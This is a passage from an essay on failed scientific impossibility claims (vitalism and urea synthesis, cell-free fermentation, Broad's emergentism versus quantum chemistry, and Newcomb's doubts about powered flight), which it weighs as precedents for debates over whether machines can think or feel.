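Ramberg traces the earliest printed version to Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry, published in volumes from 1843 to 1847. Kopp wrote that Wöhler had destroyed the accepted distinction between organic and inorganic substances, but did not say that Wöhler had refuted the vital force.

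Hermann Kolbe, a student of Wöhler's, gave a fuller account in his 1854 textbook. He wrote that the synthesis of urea and many later discoveries had brought down the wall dividing organic from inorganic compounds. Kolbe needed this story because he wanted to redefine his subject. If chemists could make organic compounds without organisms, "organic" could no longer mean "from living things", so he proposed that organic chemistry should be the study of carbon compounds, which is how chemists still define it.

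After Wöhler died in 1882, the chemist August Wilhelm von Hofmann wrote in a long obituary that the discovery had been greeted with jubilation. Later writers took this as fact. Wöhler had been trying to make something else when he made the discovery, but by 1931 *Crucibles*, Bernard Jaffe's popular history of chemistry, portrayed him as a crusader who tried again and again to discredit the vital force until one afternoon "the miracle happened".

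Ramberg then looked at 33 American textbooks of organic chemistry published between 1922 and 1996:

- 30 named Wöhler and his synthesis.
- 21 mentioned a vital force, or a gulf between organic and inorganic chemistry.
- 16 said that other syntheses also helped to end belief in the vital force.

His sample was limited to the books he could find, but the versions were so alike that a larger sample would probably not change his findings much. Textbook authors copy one another, and people in a new science like to have a founder and a date. German chemists also had a patriotic reason to choose Wöhler. The story still circulates. IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical names, has published an article that gives Wöhler's synthesis "a key role" in the demise of vitalism.

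The legend matters to the argument from past failures because it makes the precedent look better than it was. In the legend, a whole profession believed on principle that only living things could make organic compounds, and one experiment proved everyone wrong. A philosopher who learned the case from a chemistry textbook would naturally think a thinking machine might refute the sceptics in the same way.

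### Acetic acid and after

The claim that only living things can make organic compounds did fail, but it failed gradually. In 1845 Kolbe completed a synthesis of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar:

1. He combined carbon with sulphur to make carbon disulphide.
2. He heated this with chlorine, which gave carbon tetrachloride.
3. He heated the carbon tetrachloride more strongly, and some of its carbon atoms joined in pairs to form tetrachloroethylene.
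4. He treated that with chlorine and water, which gave trichloroacetic acid.
5. He used an electric current to replace the chlorine in the acid with hydrogen, leaving acetic acid.

This answered the complaint about horn, since Kolbe needed no animal or plant product. In 1944 the historian Douglas McKie argued that organic synthesis began with Kolbe, because Wöhler's ingredients had come from organisms. But McKie described Kolbe's starting material as coal, and coal is the remains of plants. If an ingredient's origin counts, it is hard to say how far back a chemist should look. Chemists stopped asking about origins because carbon from a plant reacts the same way as carbon from anywhere else.

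The French chemist Marcellin Berthelot often worked more directly from the elements than Wöhler had. In the 1850s he made formic acid, which ants produce, from carbon monoxide. In 1862 he made acetylene by passing hydrogen through an electric arc between two pieces of carbon. Each success made it harder to believe that only living things could make the remaining organic compounds.

In 1838 Wöhler and Liebig declared it certain that chemists would one day make every organic substance that was no longer part of an organism, including sugar and morphine, though they admitted they did not know how. Emil Fischer made glucose in 1890, and Marshall Gates made morphine in 1952, so they were right, but morphine took 114 years. In 1900 nobody could make morphine, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that nobody ever could.

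### Fermentation without living yeast

As chemists made more compounds, defenders of vitalism argued instead that some processes required life. Fermentation, in which sugar turns into alcohol and carbon dioxide, was a plausible example. Buchner (1907) recalled in his Nobel lecture that three researchers had reported almost simultaneously in the 1830s that yeast consists of living cells. Liebig still thought that fermentation was an ordinary chemical breakdown set off by decaying matter in the yeast. Louis Pasteur held that sugar ferments only as part of the life of the yeast.

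Pasteur had good evidence, since nobody had managed to extract the power to ferment sugar from living yeast. Chemists could extract invertin, which splits cane sugar into two simpler sugars, but that reaction is easy and simple chemicals can also cause it. Turning sugar into alcohol requires breaking bonds between carbon atoms, which chemists could not do as completely without yeast.

In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner achieved fermentation without living cells. *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* describes his method. He ground a kilogram of brewer's yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a powdery rock formed from fossil algae, until the mixture was moist. He then added water, wrapped the mixture in cloth and squeezed it in a hydraulic press at 400 to 500 atmospheres. Two pressings gave him half a litre of clear yellow juice.

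When he added an equal volume of strong sugar solution, carbon dioxide began to bubble out within 15 minutes to an hour and continued for days. In two experiments he also measured the alcohol. After subtracting what the yeast had already contained, he found that 1.2 grams had formed in one and 2.1 grams in the other. The juice fermented cane sugar, glucose, fructose and maltose, but not lactose or mannitol, which living brewer's yeast does not ferment either.

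The obvious objection was that some live cells had got through. Buchner gave several reasons to doubt it:

- The juice still worked after he passed it through a filter fine enough to stop all yeast cells.
- It still worked when he saturated it with chloroform, which should have stopped living cells.
- Under a microscope, he saw clumps of protein in the cloudy samples and no organisms.
- Some microbes did grow when he cultured one of the mixtures, but too few to explain the result, and fermentation had started too quickly for them to be the cause.

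Eduard Buchner concluded that fermentation does not need "an apparatus as complicated as the yeast cell". He thought a dissolved protein was responsible and called it zymase. Biochemists later found that zymase is a mixture of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and that about a dozen of them take part in turning glucose into alcohol.

Buchner could also explain why earlier attempts to extract zymase had probably failed. Chemists obtained invertin by heating yeast to 150°C and then adding alcohol, but zymase loses most of its power at 40 to 50°C, and alcohol makes it almost insoluble. The repeated failures had seemed to show that fermentation needs life, but they happened because the standard extraction method ruined the substance chemists were looking for.

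Shao writes in *Edward Buchner* that, after some controversy, the experiment settled the dispute between Pasteur and Liebig. Critics suggested that the juice still contained dissolved living cell substance. Buchner had supported this objection by writing that zymase was closer to living protoplasm than invertin was. He and his colleagues eventually persuaded most chemists that it was an enzyme. A vitalist could still have pointed out that yeast had made the zymase, just as an animal had grown the horn. But by then the claim had narrowed from "only a living cell can ferment sugar" to "only a living cell can make the substance that ferments sugar". Chemists undermined much of this narrower claim in 1969, when they assembled an enzyme from amino acids.

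### An empirical mistake

The history supports LaPorte's view that experiments could always have refuted the claim about organic compounds. Everyone could say in advance what would count against it, namely an organic compound that no organism had made. People disputed whether urea was a fair example and horn a fair ingredient, but they could settle those disputes by making other compounds from other ingredients.

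The grounds for the claim were also largely empirical. Kolbe said that chemists had believed in special laws for organic compounds because earlier attempts to make them had failed, and because these compounds break down so easily when they rot, ferment or get hot. Both observations were correct, but the chemists had generalised too far from them, as scientists often do. Driesch's proofs were very different, because they depended on what he could imagine a machine doing.

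So vitalism's most famous failed claim rested mostly on chemists' failed attempts rather than on armchair argument. It counts mainly against a sceptic who says that no machine will have a mind because every attempt to build one has disappointed. Buchner's yeast juice shows how such reasoning can go wrong.

### What makes synthetic urea urea

Everyone now accepts that synthetic urea is real urea. Factories make more than a hundred million tonnes of it a year, mostly for fertiliser, and plants use it just as they use urea from a cow. The liver makes urea through a cycle of reactions that Hans Krebs and Kurt Henseleit worked out in 1932. Wöhler's method was nothing like this cycle, but it produced the same compound. LaPorte makes the same point about vitamin C, which is identical whether it comes from an orange tree or a laboratory.

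A substance is urea if it has the right atoms in the right arrangement, and its reactions follow from that. Chemists could therefore test whether a substance was urea regardless of who or what had made it. A banknote is different because it has to come from the right printer, so even a perfect copy is a forgery.

Wöhler's experiment also shows that the choice of test matters. If he had looked only at the proportions of the elements, he could not have told urea from ammonium cyanate. He had to see how the crystals reacted, and later chemists explained the reactions by working out the structures. Similarly, a machine might match a person on one measure, such as its answers to typed questions, but differ in a way that matters more.

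Fermentation is a closer comparison because a mind seems to be a process rather than a substance. Buchner identified the carbon dioxide and alcohol that his juice produced and found that it acted on the same sugars as living yeast, which showed that it was fermenting sugar. If having a mind consists of doing certain things, a machine could pass this kind of test.

If having a mind also requires experience, it is less clear what to compare. Wöhler could treat urea from a flask and urea from urine with nitric acid and compare the results. No such test exists for experience, even in people. Each person knows their own experience directly, and judges that other people have it because they have similar behavior and similar bodies. A machine that behaved like a person would provide only the behavioral evidence. Chemists never had to decide what to conclude from such partial evidence, since they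 could always run another test on the urea.

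## Chemical bonds: the claim that compounds cannot be explained by their parts

By the 1920s chemists could make many compounds, but they could not explain why a compound is so unlike its elements. Sodium is a metal that reacts violently with water, and chlorine is a poisonous gas, yet together they make table salt. Philosophers now known as the British emergentists suspected that no explanation was possible. Emergentism is the view that some wholes have properties that nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of their parts.

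Emergentism began with Mill. In *System of Logic*, where he also attacked arguments from inconceivability, he wrote that the properties of water cannot be traced to those of hydrogen and oxygen. George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" in 1875 and held that nobody could discern nitric acid in nitrogen and oxygen before doing the experiment. Garrett describes later emergentism as a compromise that took mechanism from the materialists and the rejection of reduction from the vitalists. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the most careful statement of it in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925).

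### Clocks, entelechies and silver chloride

Broad thought that vitalists and mechanists should have asked whether physics could explain chemistry before asking whether it could explain life, because substances that react chemically behave very differently from billiard balls that collide. He distinguished three ways of explaining why one thing behaves differently from another.

One way to explain why two things behave differently is to name an ingredient that only one of them has. Silver chloride behaves differently from table salt because it contains silver where salt contains sodium. Driesch's entelechy was supposed to be an ingredient of this kind, but Broad thought it a poor one. Chemists had isolated many elements and could move a group of atoms from one compound to another and see how the properties changed, but nobody had isolated an entelechy or moved one from a living man into a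 corpse. Broad also noticed a gap in Driesch's proofs. He wrote that even the smallest piece anyone can cut from an embryo may contain an enormous number of similar microscopic structures, each enormously complex. He was right, since nearly every cell has a full set of genes.

The other two ways rely only on how the parts are arranged. On a mechanistic theory, someone who knew how the parts behave alone, or in simpler wholes, could work out what the whole would do. For example, a person who had never seen a clock could predict its behaviour from a description of its wheels and springs. On an emergent theory, the parts and their arrangement still determine what the whole does, so any whole with the same parts in the same arrangement will do the same, but nobody could work out this behaviour in advance.

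Broad thought that logic alone could not predict even what a clock does, because a prediction always needs both a description of how each part behaves by itself and a separate rule for combining the parts. Two taps that each deliver ten litres a minute may deliver less than twenty together if they share a pipe. Physicists had to learn from experiment how forces combine, but the rule they found works for every machine. Chemists had no such general rule. They could study silver, chlorine and every other compound of either element without learning what silver chloride was like. So far as anyone knew, Broad wrote, the law connecting silver chloride with its elements was "an unique and ultimate law", which chemists could discover only by studying samples of silver chloride.

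### The mathematical archangel

Broad wanted to separate this problem from human weakness at mathematics. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and could see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride without a sample. If chemistry is mechanistic, he could deduce which elements combine, in what proportions, and how the compounds react.

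Broad's example of ammonia belongs to the second case. If chemistry is mechanistic, the archangel could deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen combine into a compound with three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that this compound is a gas that dissolves readily in water. He could not deduce what it smells like. He could predict changes in the lining of the nose and in the nerves, but he could not know that a smell would accompany them unless someone told him or he had smelled ammonia himself.

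Broad claimed that both chemistry and the smells and colours of things involved emergence, but he was much surer about smells and colours. He thought chemistry offered the most plausible example of emergence, yet he saw no a priori reason why a mechanistic chemistry should be impossible. He also admitted that a law might look emergent only because people knew too little about microscopic structure or were bad at mathematics. He made no such allowance for the laws connecting smells and colours with particles, which he said were "necessarily of the emergent type".

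### Why two hydrogen atoms stick together

In 1926, a year after Broad's book, Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for the behaviour of electrons. In 1927 two young German physicists, Walter Heitler and Fritz London, applied it to the simplest molecule, a pair of hydrogen atoms. Each atom has one electron and is electrically neutral, so it was not obvious why two of them should attract each other at all. The calculation went roughly like this:

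1. Start with two separate atoms, with electron 1 near nucleus A and electron 2 near nucleus B. Write this as a(1)b(2), where a and b are the known states of an electron in a lone hydrogen atom.
2. Electrons are indistinguishable, so the arrangement with the two swapped, a(2)b(1), is just as good. Quantum mechanics allows the pair to be in a combination of both.
3. Combine them by adding or by subtracting:

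ψ₊ = a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1)

ψ₋ = a(1)b(2) − a(2)b(1)

4. Calculate the energy of each combination for different distances between the nuclei:

E₊ = 2E_H + (J + K)/(1 + S²)

E₋ = 2E_H + (J − K)/(1 − S²)

Here E_H is the energy of a lone hydrogen atom, so 2E_H is the energy of two atoms far apart. S measures how much the states a and b overlap. J is the change in electrical energy if each electron stays with its own nucleus, and produces only a weak attraction. K appears only because the electrons can change places. At moderate distances K is large and negative, which puts E₊ well below 2E_H. The atoms then release energy when they come together, and they are bonded in the sense that separating them takes energy. E₋ is above 2E_H, so atoms in that state repel each other.

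When two atoms bond, each electron they share spreads over both nuclei, and more of the electron cloud lies between them. Electrons shared this way have less energy than electrons confined to separate atoms.

When physicists worked out all the terms exactly, the method gave only about two thirds of the measured strength of the bond. It put the nuclei about 0.87 ångströms apart, compared with a measured 0.74 (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). By 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had calculated the strength to within about one per cent of the measured value. In the 1960s Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated a bond slightly stronger than the one the spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg had measured. Herzberg measured it again and in 1970 reported a value that agreed with theirs.

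Heitler and London deduced that hydrogen atoms would join from what physicists already knew about electrons and single atoms, without needing any measurements of hydrogen molecules. The equation they used also applies to other molecules, and a chemist can write it down knowing only the masses and charges of the nuclei and electrons. It is the general rule of composition that Broad said chemistry lacked. Chemists now use it to calculate that ammonia is a low pyramid with the nitrogen atom at the top.

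In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac claimed that the laws needed for "the whole of chemistry" were known, but added that the equations were usually far too complicated to solve (quoted in Hendry, *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*). That would not have supported Broad's claim, because he had invented the archangel to set aside difficulties of calculation.

### Did quantum mechanics end the movement?

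In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* (1992), the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argues that emergentism was a coherent hypothesis about nature that advances in science showed to be false. He finds no philosophical mistake in it, and he thinks it is no coincidence that its last major work appeared just before the quantum revolution.

Hilbert and Sartenaer reply in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* that philosophers' objections brought about the decline of British emergentism. In 1926 Stephen Pepper posed a dilemma: if an emergent property depends completely on the parts, it adds nothing to them, and if it does not, emergentism turns into dualism. Others disliked the way emergentists declared their own subject closed to inquiry. Samuel Alexander had written that emergent qualities cannot be explained and that an investigator should accept them with "natural piety".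 The logical empiricists, who wanted to unify the sciences and were becoming the dominant school, found this hard to accept.

Hilbert and Sartenaer also show that many people at the time thought quantum theory *supported* emergence. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler listed it in 1926 among the signs that scientists were beginning to recognise emergence. Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Emergentism revived in the 1960s and 1970s, when logical empiricism was in decline and quantum mechanics was as well established as ever.

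Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case about why people lost interest, but they are less fair to Broad. They endorse an old objection that he had no reason to think people could know the laws of motion without observation, but not the laws of chemistry. Broad thought people had to learn both from experience. He thought mechanics was different because one rule covered every case. They also cite the smell of ammonia to illustrate his view of chemical reactions, but he used it to show what would remain unexplained if that view were wrong.

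They do not, however, contest McLaughlin's further claim that emergentism is false, and that question matters more for the argument from past failures. Philosophers may have dropped Broad's view, as biologists dropped Driesch's, without waiting for a refutation. The hydrogen calculation would count against the chemical claim even if no emergentist had known of it.

### Different molecules, same equation

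A more serious dispute concerns how much of chemistry quantum mechanics explains. Urea and ammonium cyanate, which Wöhler had to tell apart, contain exactly the same atoms. So do acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentions. The full quantum equation for a molecule lists its nuclei and electrons but does not specify which atoms are joined, so both members of a pair have the same equation. Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, calls this a long-standing problem because it means that chemists cannot strictly derive a molecule's structure from quantum mechanics.

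In practice, chemists get round this difficulty by treating the nuclei, which are thousands of times heavier than electrons, as stationary. They choose positions for the nuclei and solve the equation for the electrons alone. Hendry objects that this assumes the structure it is supposed to explain. He thinks that structure may be strongly emergent, meaning that the whole molecule influences how its parts behave. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* replies that strong emergence does not follow from the objection. Even if the quantum description at one moment does not determine what happens next, a further argument is needed to show that the chemical structure does.

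Hendry's objection does little to support Broad. Broad defined an emergent property as one that nobody could deduce even from knowing the parts *and their arrangement*, so his definition allows a chemist to put in the positions of the nuclei. The archangel could also manage without being told the arrangement, by calculating the energy of every possible arrangement and picking out those in which any small shift of the nuclei would raise it. Acetone and propionaldehyde would both be among them, and he could predict how each would react without having seen either. He might still wonder why nuclei have definite positions at all. That is a real puzzle about quantum mechanics, but it concerns molecules in general, whereas Broad thought that silver chloride might need a law of its own.

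### The smell of ammonia

Of the failed claims considered so far, the chemical one is the most like the claim that no description of a brain or a machine could explain experience. While Wöhler and Kolbe made certain compounds, Heitler and London deduced something that philosophers had suggested perhaps no intellect could deduce. Broad had said clearly what would count as a deduction, so we can tell that they succeeded. Anyone who sees no way to explain experience in terms of neurons today has reason to remember that in 1925 a very able philosopher, well informed about science, saw no way to explain compounds in terms of atoms, and that physicists found the beginning of an explanation within two years.

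Broad's caution weakens the precedent. He reported that chemists had not found a general law and allowed that they might, so he was hardly claiming by reasoning alone that it was impossible. Lewes's remark about nitric acid is closer to that kind of claim.

The success of quantum chemistry does not refute Broad's other claim, because he had already assumed that success when he made it. His archangel can predict all of ammonia's chemistry but not its smell. Heitler and London calculated an energy and a distance from charges, masses and distances, and a smell is not a quantity of that kind. Broad made the same point about colour. Anyone can describe a movement nobody has seen by giving its speed and direction, but he thought that nobody could form the idea of sky-blue without having seen it, however long they reflected on other colours.

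That last point is open to doubt. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade, and researchers can train computer programs to predict from a molecule's structure which words people will use for its smell. But Hume's observer has seen other blues, and the programs learn from the reports of people who have smelled other molecules, while the archangel has to start with no smells at all. His difficulty is an early form of what David Chalmers later called the hard problem. In a 1997 passage that Hilbert and Sartenaer quote, McLaughlin rules out emergence only for mental properties that "admit of functional analysis", meaning roughly that they can be defined by what they do.

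Broad's view of smell, even if correct, does not imply that a machine could never smell anything. He thought that anything with the right parts in the right arrangement has the emergent property, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. But he also wrote that nothing composed differently from silver chloride has its properties, and he described the behaviour of living things in the same terms. If smelling were like that, a machine made of other materials could not do it. Broad thought people can discover such laws only from actual cases, so they would have to examine the machine. An engineer could build a machine that detects ammonia and backs away from it, but examining it would reveal only more of what the archangel could already predict.

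## Flight: the claim that heavy machines could not carry a person

In October 1903 Simon Newcomb, then the most famous astronomer in the United States, published an article arguing that people could not expect to fly in heavy machines with the materials and engines they had. Eight weeks later Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew one. Writers on artificial intelligence have cited Newcomb as an expert who declared something impossible just before it happened, but he was more careful in his articles than that reputation suggests. Popular accounts also misdate or misquote some of the best-known remarks about flight from his time.

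### What Newcomb wrote

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), Newcomb declined to say whether a flying machine was possible. If he said no, he expected readers to remind him of things that other thinkers had declared impossible and that later came to pass. He answered that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" was not a sound inference about a wonder that people had long sought and never found. Inventors had produced the railway and the telephone, which nobody had imagined in 1800, but they had not produced the flying machine that everybody had already imagined by then. He compared flight with squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

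Newcomb had therefore considered the argument from past failures and rejected it. He was right that a list of past wonders does not show that the next one is coming. He could also be a good judge of what would fail, and in the same article he mocked a Congress-funded scheme to make rain in Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. But his own rule, that inventors do not solve the problems people have worked on longest, also generalised from a few examples.

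Newcomb's main argument was about size. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force".

Newcomb's second article, "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", appeared in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. He reprinted most of it, with passages from the first, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He admitted that birds fly easily but denied that this proved a man could. He argued that a bird has its own brain and muscles, while a flying machine would have to carry a pilot as 150 pounds of dead weight. He also asked how the pilot could land, since only speed would keep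 him in the air.

In his most quoted sentence, from the 1906 book, Newcomb claimed to have demonstrated that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances. He called the demonstration "as complete" as that of any physical fact could be. By then the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, and in October 1905 they had flown 24 miles without landing. Yet Newcomb had become more pessimistic. In 1903, according to Today in Science History, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would bring natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than a bird. In the book he said only that this was "not impossible".

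### Kelvin and the *New York Times*

On 8 December 1896, Lord Kelvin wrote a short letter to Baden Baden-Powell, who was trying to revive the Aeronautical Society in London. Kelvin declined to join because he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning. The letter is evidence that an eminent physicist expected flight to fail, but he gave no argument and did not claim to know that it had to fail. The statement that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" is also attributed to him, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists it as a misquotation with no known authentic source.

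The *New York Times* did publish the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, on 9 October 1903. Two days earlier, a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had slid off its launching platform and fallen into the Potomac River. The editorial's writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might then need "from one million to ten million years" to build a machine that flew. The Wrights made their first flight 69 days after the editorial (Funnell 2025, *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*).

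The writer was joking about the figures but gave a reason for the delay. He argued that a bird that wants to fly keeps trying until it can, whereas a machine is passive matter and does only what natural laws make it do. He suggested that living matter might advance its own development through effort. This is close to vitalism and more philosophical than any objection in Newcomb's articles. But it was irrelevant to whether a wing could lift a man, because the upward push of air on a wing doesn't depend on a desire to fly. Not every journalist jeered. In *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, a magazine writer regretted the newspaper comment more than the failure itself.

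### Doubling the size of a flying machine

Newcomb's geometry was correct. To see what follows from it, start with the upward force on a wing:

lift = ½ρv²SC

Here ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. In level flight the lift equals the weight W. If the shape and tilt stay the same, the speed must therefore grow with the square root of the weight on each square metre of wing:

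v ∝ √(W/S)

The engine has to overcome drag, and the power this takes is drag multiplied by speed. For machines of the same shape and tilt, drag is roughly a fixed fraction of weight, so:

power ∝ Wv

Taking the original machine as 1, enlarging it has these effects:

| | Original | Twice as long | Four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Wing area | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Speed needed | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
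| Power needed | 1 | 11.3 | 128 |
| Power needed per kilogram | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

The Wrights had encountered this problem as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and each flew worse than the last. They explained in The Century in 1908 that a machine twice as long needs eight times the power. That figure accounts for the extra weight but not the extra speed.

Newcomb also overlooked that a larger machine can fly faster. He imagined a flyer small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button. If each dimension were doubled, he said, it could support only four times the total weight, because it would have only four times the wing area. That is true if it flies no faster than before. But at 1.4 times the speed, each square centimetre of wing supports twice as much, so the larger machine can support eight times the weight, which is what doubling its dimensions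 requires.

Size is still a disadvantage. Newcomb estimated that an engine twice as long would give between four and eight times the power, but a flying machine twice as long needs eleven times the power. The disadvantage grows slowly with size, though. If the watchmaker's flyer weighs 10 grams and a machine with a pilot weighs 340 kilograms, the larger machine is about 32 times as long, so it must fly nearly six times as fast and needs nearly six times as much power per kilogram. Whether an engineer can supply that much power depends on how good engines are, so it can't be determined from geometry alone.

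Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had pointed out that a designer could get round Newcomb's law by, in effect, joining many small machines together instead of enlarging one. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law applied only to machines built on exactly the same model. He conceded more than he realised, because nobody was proposing to build an enlarged copy of a small machine.

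### What the Wright Flyer showed

*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, a letter of March 1904, quotes figures for the Wrights' machine that the French aviator Ferdinand Ferber had passed on to a colleague. According to these figures, the machine weighed 338.61 kilograms, had 47.3 square metres of wing and carried a 12-horsepower engine. On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds. The fourth lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet over the ground against a wind of about 20 miles an hour, so the machine was moving through the air at about 30 miles an hour.

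According to the Wrights, their propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work. At 30 miles an hour, that is enough to overcome about 440 newtons of drag, less than a seventh of the machine's weight. The engine was too weak to lift the Flyer straight up but could keep it in the air by pushing it forwards.

Newcomb had said a flying machine might need a metal sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton. The Flyer's wings had about an eighth of that area and were made of cotton cloth over a wooden frame. They were stiff because the Wrights placed one above the other and braced them with struts and wires, like a bridge. The brothers took this arrangement from earlier experimenters, so anyone could have used it in 1901.

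The Wrights did not need a new kind of engine either. Theirs weighed about 180 pounds, or 15 pounds per horsepower. Nine years earlier, in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894), Chanute had reported a steam engine of 10.7 pounds per horsepower and another, by the inventor Hiram Maxim, of only 8. He judged them light enough to make a start. Langley's machine fell into the river even though its petrol engine weighed only about 4 pounds per horsepower.

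The fear that a pilot could not land was already out of date. Otto Lilienthal had glided down hillsides in Germany in the 1890s, and the Wrights made nearly a thousand glides in September and October 1902. Newcomb was right that an aeroplane drops if it slows down too much, but a pilot can keep up speed by descending gently and land that way.

The Wrights thought that the difficult problem was balance, which Newcomb had hardly discussed. They controlled the Flyer by twisting its wings, which let the pilot increase the lift on one side and reduce it on the other. The pilot was therefore more than dead weight, because he did the job of a bird's nervous system. Their 1901 glider had lifted much less than the published tables of air pressure predicted, so they built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. They found that the tables were unreliable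 and that the true figures were less favourable to flight, but the new measurements allowed them to design wings that would work.

The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* reported in 1908 that Newcomb still doubted whether anyone had made great practical progress. His reputation also made it easier to dismiss reports of flight. *They Wouldn't Believe* recounts that Americans who knew of his argument saw no reason to trust stories that two obscure bicycle repairmen had flown. In 1911, two years after Newcomb's death, Harry Atwood flew in stages from St. Louis to New York. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" alongside news of the trip.

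### A forecast with conditions

Newcomb argued that flight was out of reach with known materials and engines, not that it was inconceivable, and he described discoveries that would change his mind, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel. The geometry of squares and cubes is a priori, but his argument also depended on empirical facts about engines, wings and metals, much of which he could have looked up. He was making an engineering forecast rather than an armchair impossibility claim, and it failed because he had some of the facts wrong.

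Newcomb's certainty rested partly on armchair reasoning. To show that "no possible combination" of known things would fly, he had to rule out every design, but he had considered only a few. Hans Driesch took a similar step when he rejected every machine he could think of and concluded that no machine could build an embryo. People who knew far more than Newcomb about flying also made bad forecasts. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that, after the disappointments of 1901, he had told Orville men would not fly for fifty years.

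Newcomb's mistake, like the chemists' about organic compounds, counts against sceptics who argue from the limits of current hardware or the poor results of current programs. It has much less bearing on the claim that no machine of any speed or design could understand or feel anything, because that is not a forecast about engineering.

### Birds and brains

Nobody in 1903 could sensibly have said that an object heavier than air could not fly, because people saw birds do it every day. Birds were an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible. But a condor weighs much less than a man, so birds did not show that anything as heavy as a man could fly. (Palaeontologists have since found the remains of flying reptiles that many of them think weighed 200 kilograms or more.) Birds also did not show that wood and cloth could replace bone and muscle.

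Brains seem to play the same part for thought that birds played for flight. If a human brain is a physical object and produces a mind, then some arrangement of matter can produce a mind. In one respect this is a better proof than birds provided, because an aeroplane with a pilot is much heavier than a condor, while a brain already does everything a human mind does, on about 20 watts.

The comparison with flight is weaker in another respect. Everyone agreed that a bird's body was enough to make it fly, but dualists, who think that the mind is not physical, deny that a brain is enough to make a mind. For them the brain is no existence proof. Even people who accept the proof can dispute how far it extends. Newcomb wrote that birds fly by a force "peculiar to the animal creation", meaning muscles controlled by nerves, and that no mechanism had come near it. He was right about muscle, which engineers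 still find hard to imitate, but an aeroplane does not need it. A philosopher may similarly hold that brains have some biological property that computers lack. The question is whether a mind needs that property or whether, like muscle in flight, it is only one way of getting the result. In 1903 engineers could answer that question about flight by building a machine without muscles and seeing whether it flew.

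### How flight entered the debate about AI

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared thinking machines with flying ones in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (1960). He preferred to treat intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions, so that a machine could be ahead of people on some and behind on others. He thought that people instead argued as if a machine must either have intelligence or lack it. Flying ability also varies along many dimensions. An airliner is faster than a swallow and carries more, but it cannot catch a fly or perch on a wire. Armer's proposal makes disputes about ability easier to settle, since people can compare performances one at a time. It helps less with disputes about whether machines have experiences, because nobody has a comparable test for experience.

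The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke made Newcomb notorious. In "Hazards of Prophecy", the opening chapters of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), he described two ways forecasters go wrong: failure of nerve, which is refusing to accept what the known facts imply, and failure of imagination, which is not allowing for facts that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke charged Newcomb with a failure of nerve because he had allowed for new discoveries but had not seen that the means of flight already existed. Clarke also proposed a rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is very probably wrong. Later in the book, Clarke predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence.

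Clarke's distinction is more useful than his rule, which he supported only with a collection of failures. A sceptic about machine minds would be guilty of a failure of nerve only if the known facts already showed that machines can have minds. They don't show that machines can have conscious experience, because there is no accepted theory of it that could do what aerodynamics did for the Wrights.

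In "On Computational Wings" (*Scientific American*, 1998), the AI researchers Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes compared opposition to AI with the long campaign against artificial flight. They noted that critics had offered proofs that intelligent machines were impossible while the field was flourishing. But they were mainly criticising their own colleagues. Would-be aviators had wasted centuries copying birds, they argued, and AI researchers were making the same mistake by trying to build a machine that could pass for a person. They wanted researchers to look for general principles of intelligence, as aeronautical engineers had found general principles of flight.

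Imitating birds did help the Wright brothers somewhat. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built their machine to twist its wings too. They copied this principle but left out the flapping and the feathers. To copy a brain as selectively, an engineer would have to know which of its features a mind needs and which can be left out.

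### Why flying is easier to recognise than thinking

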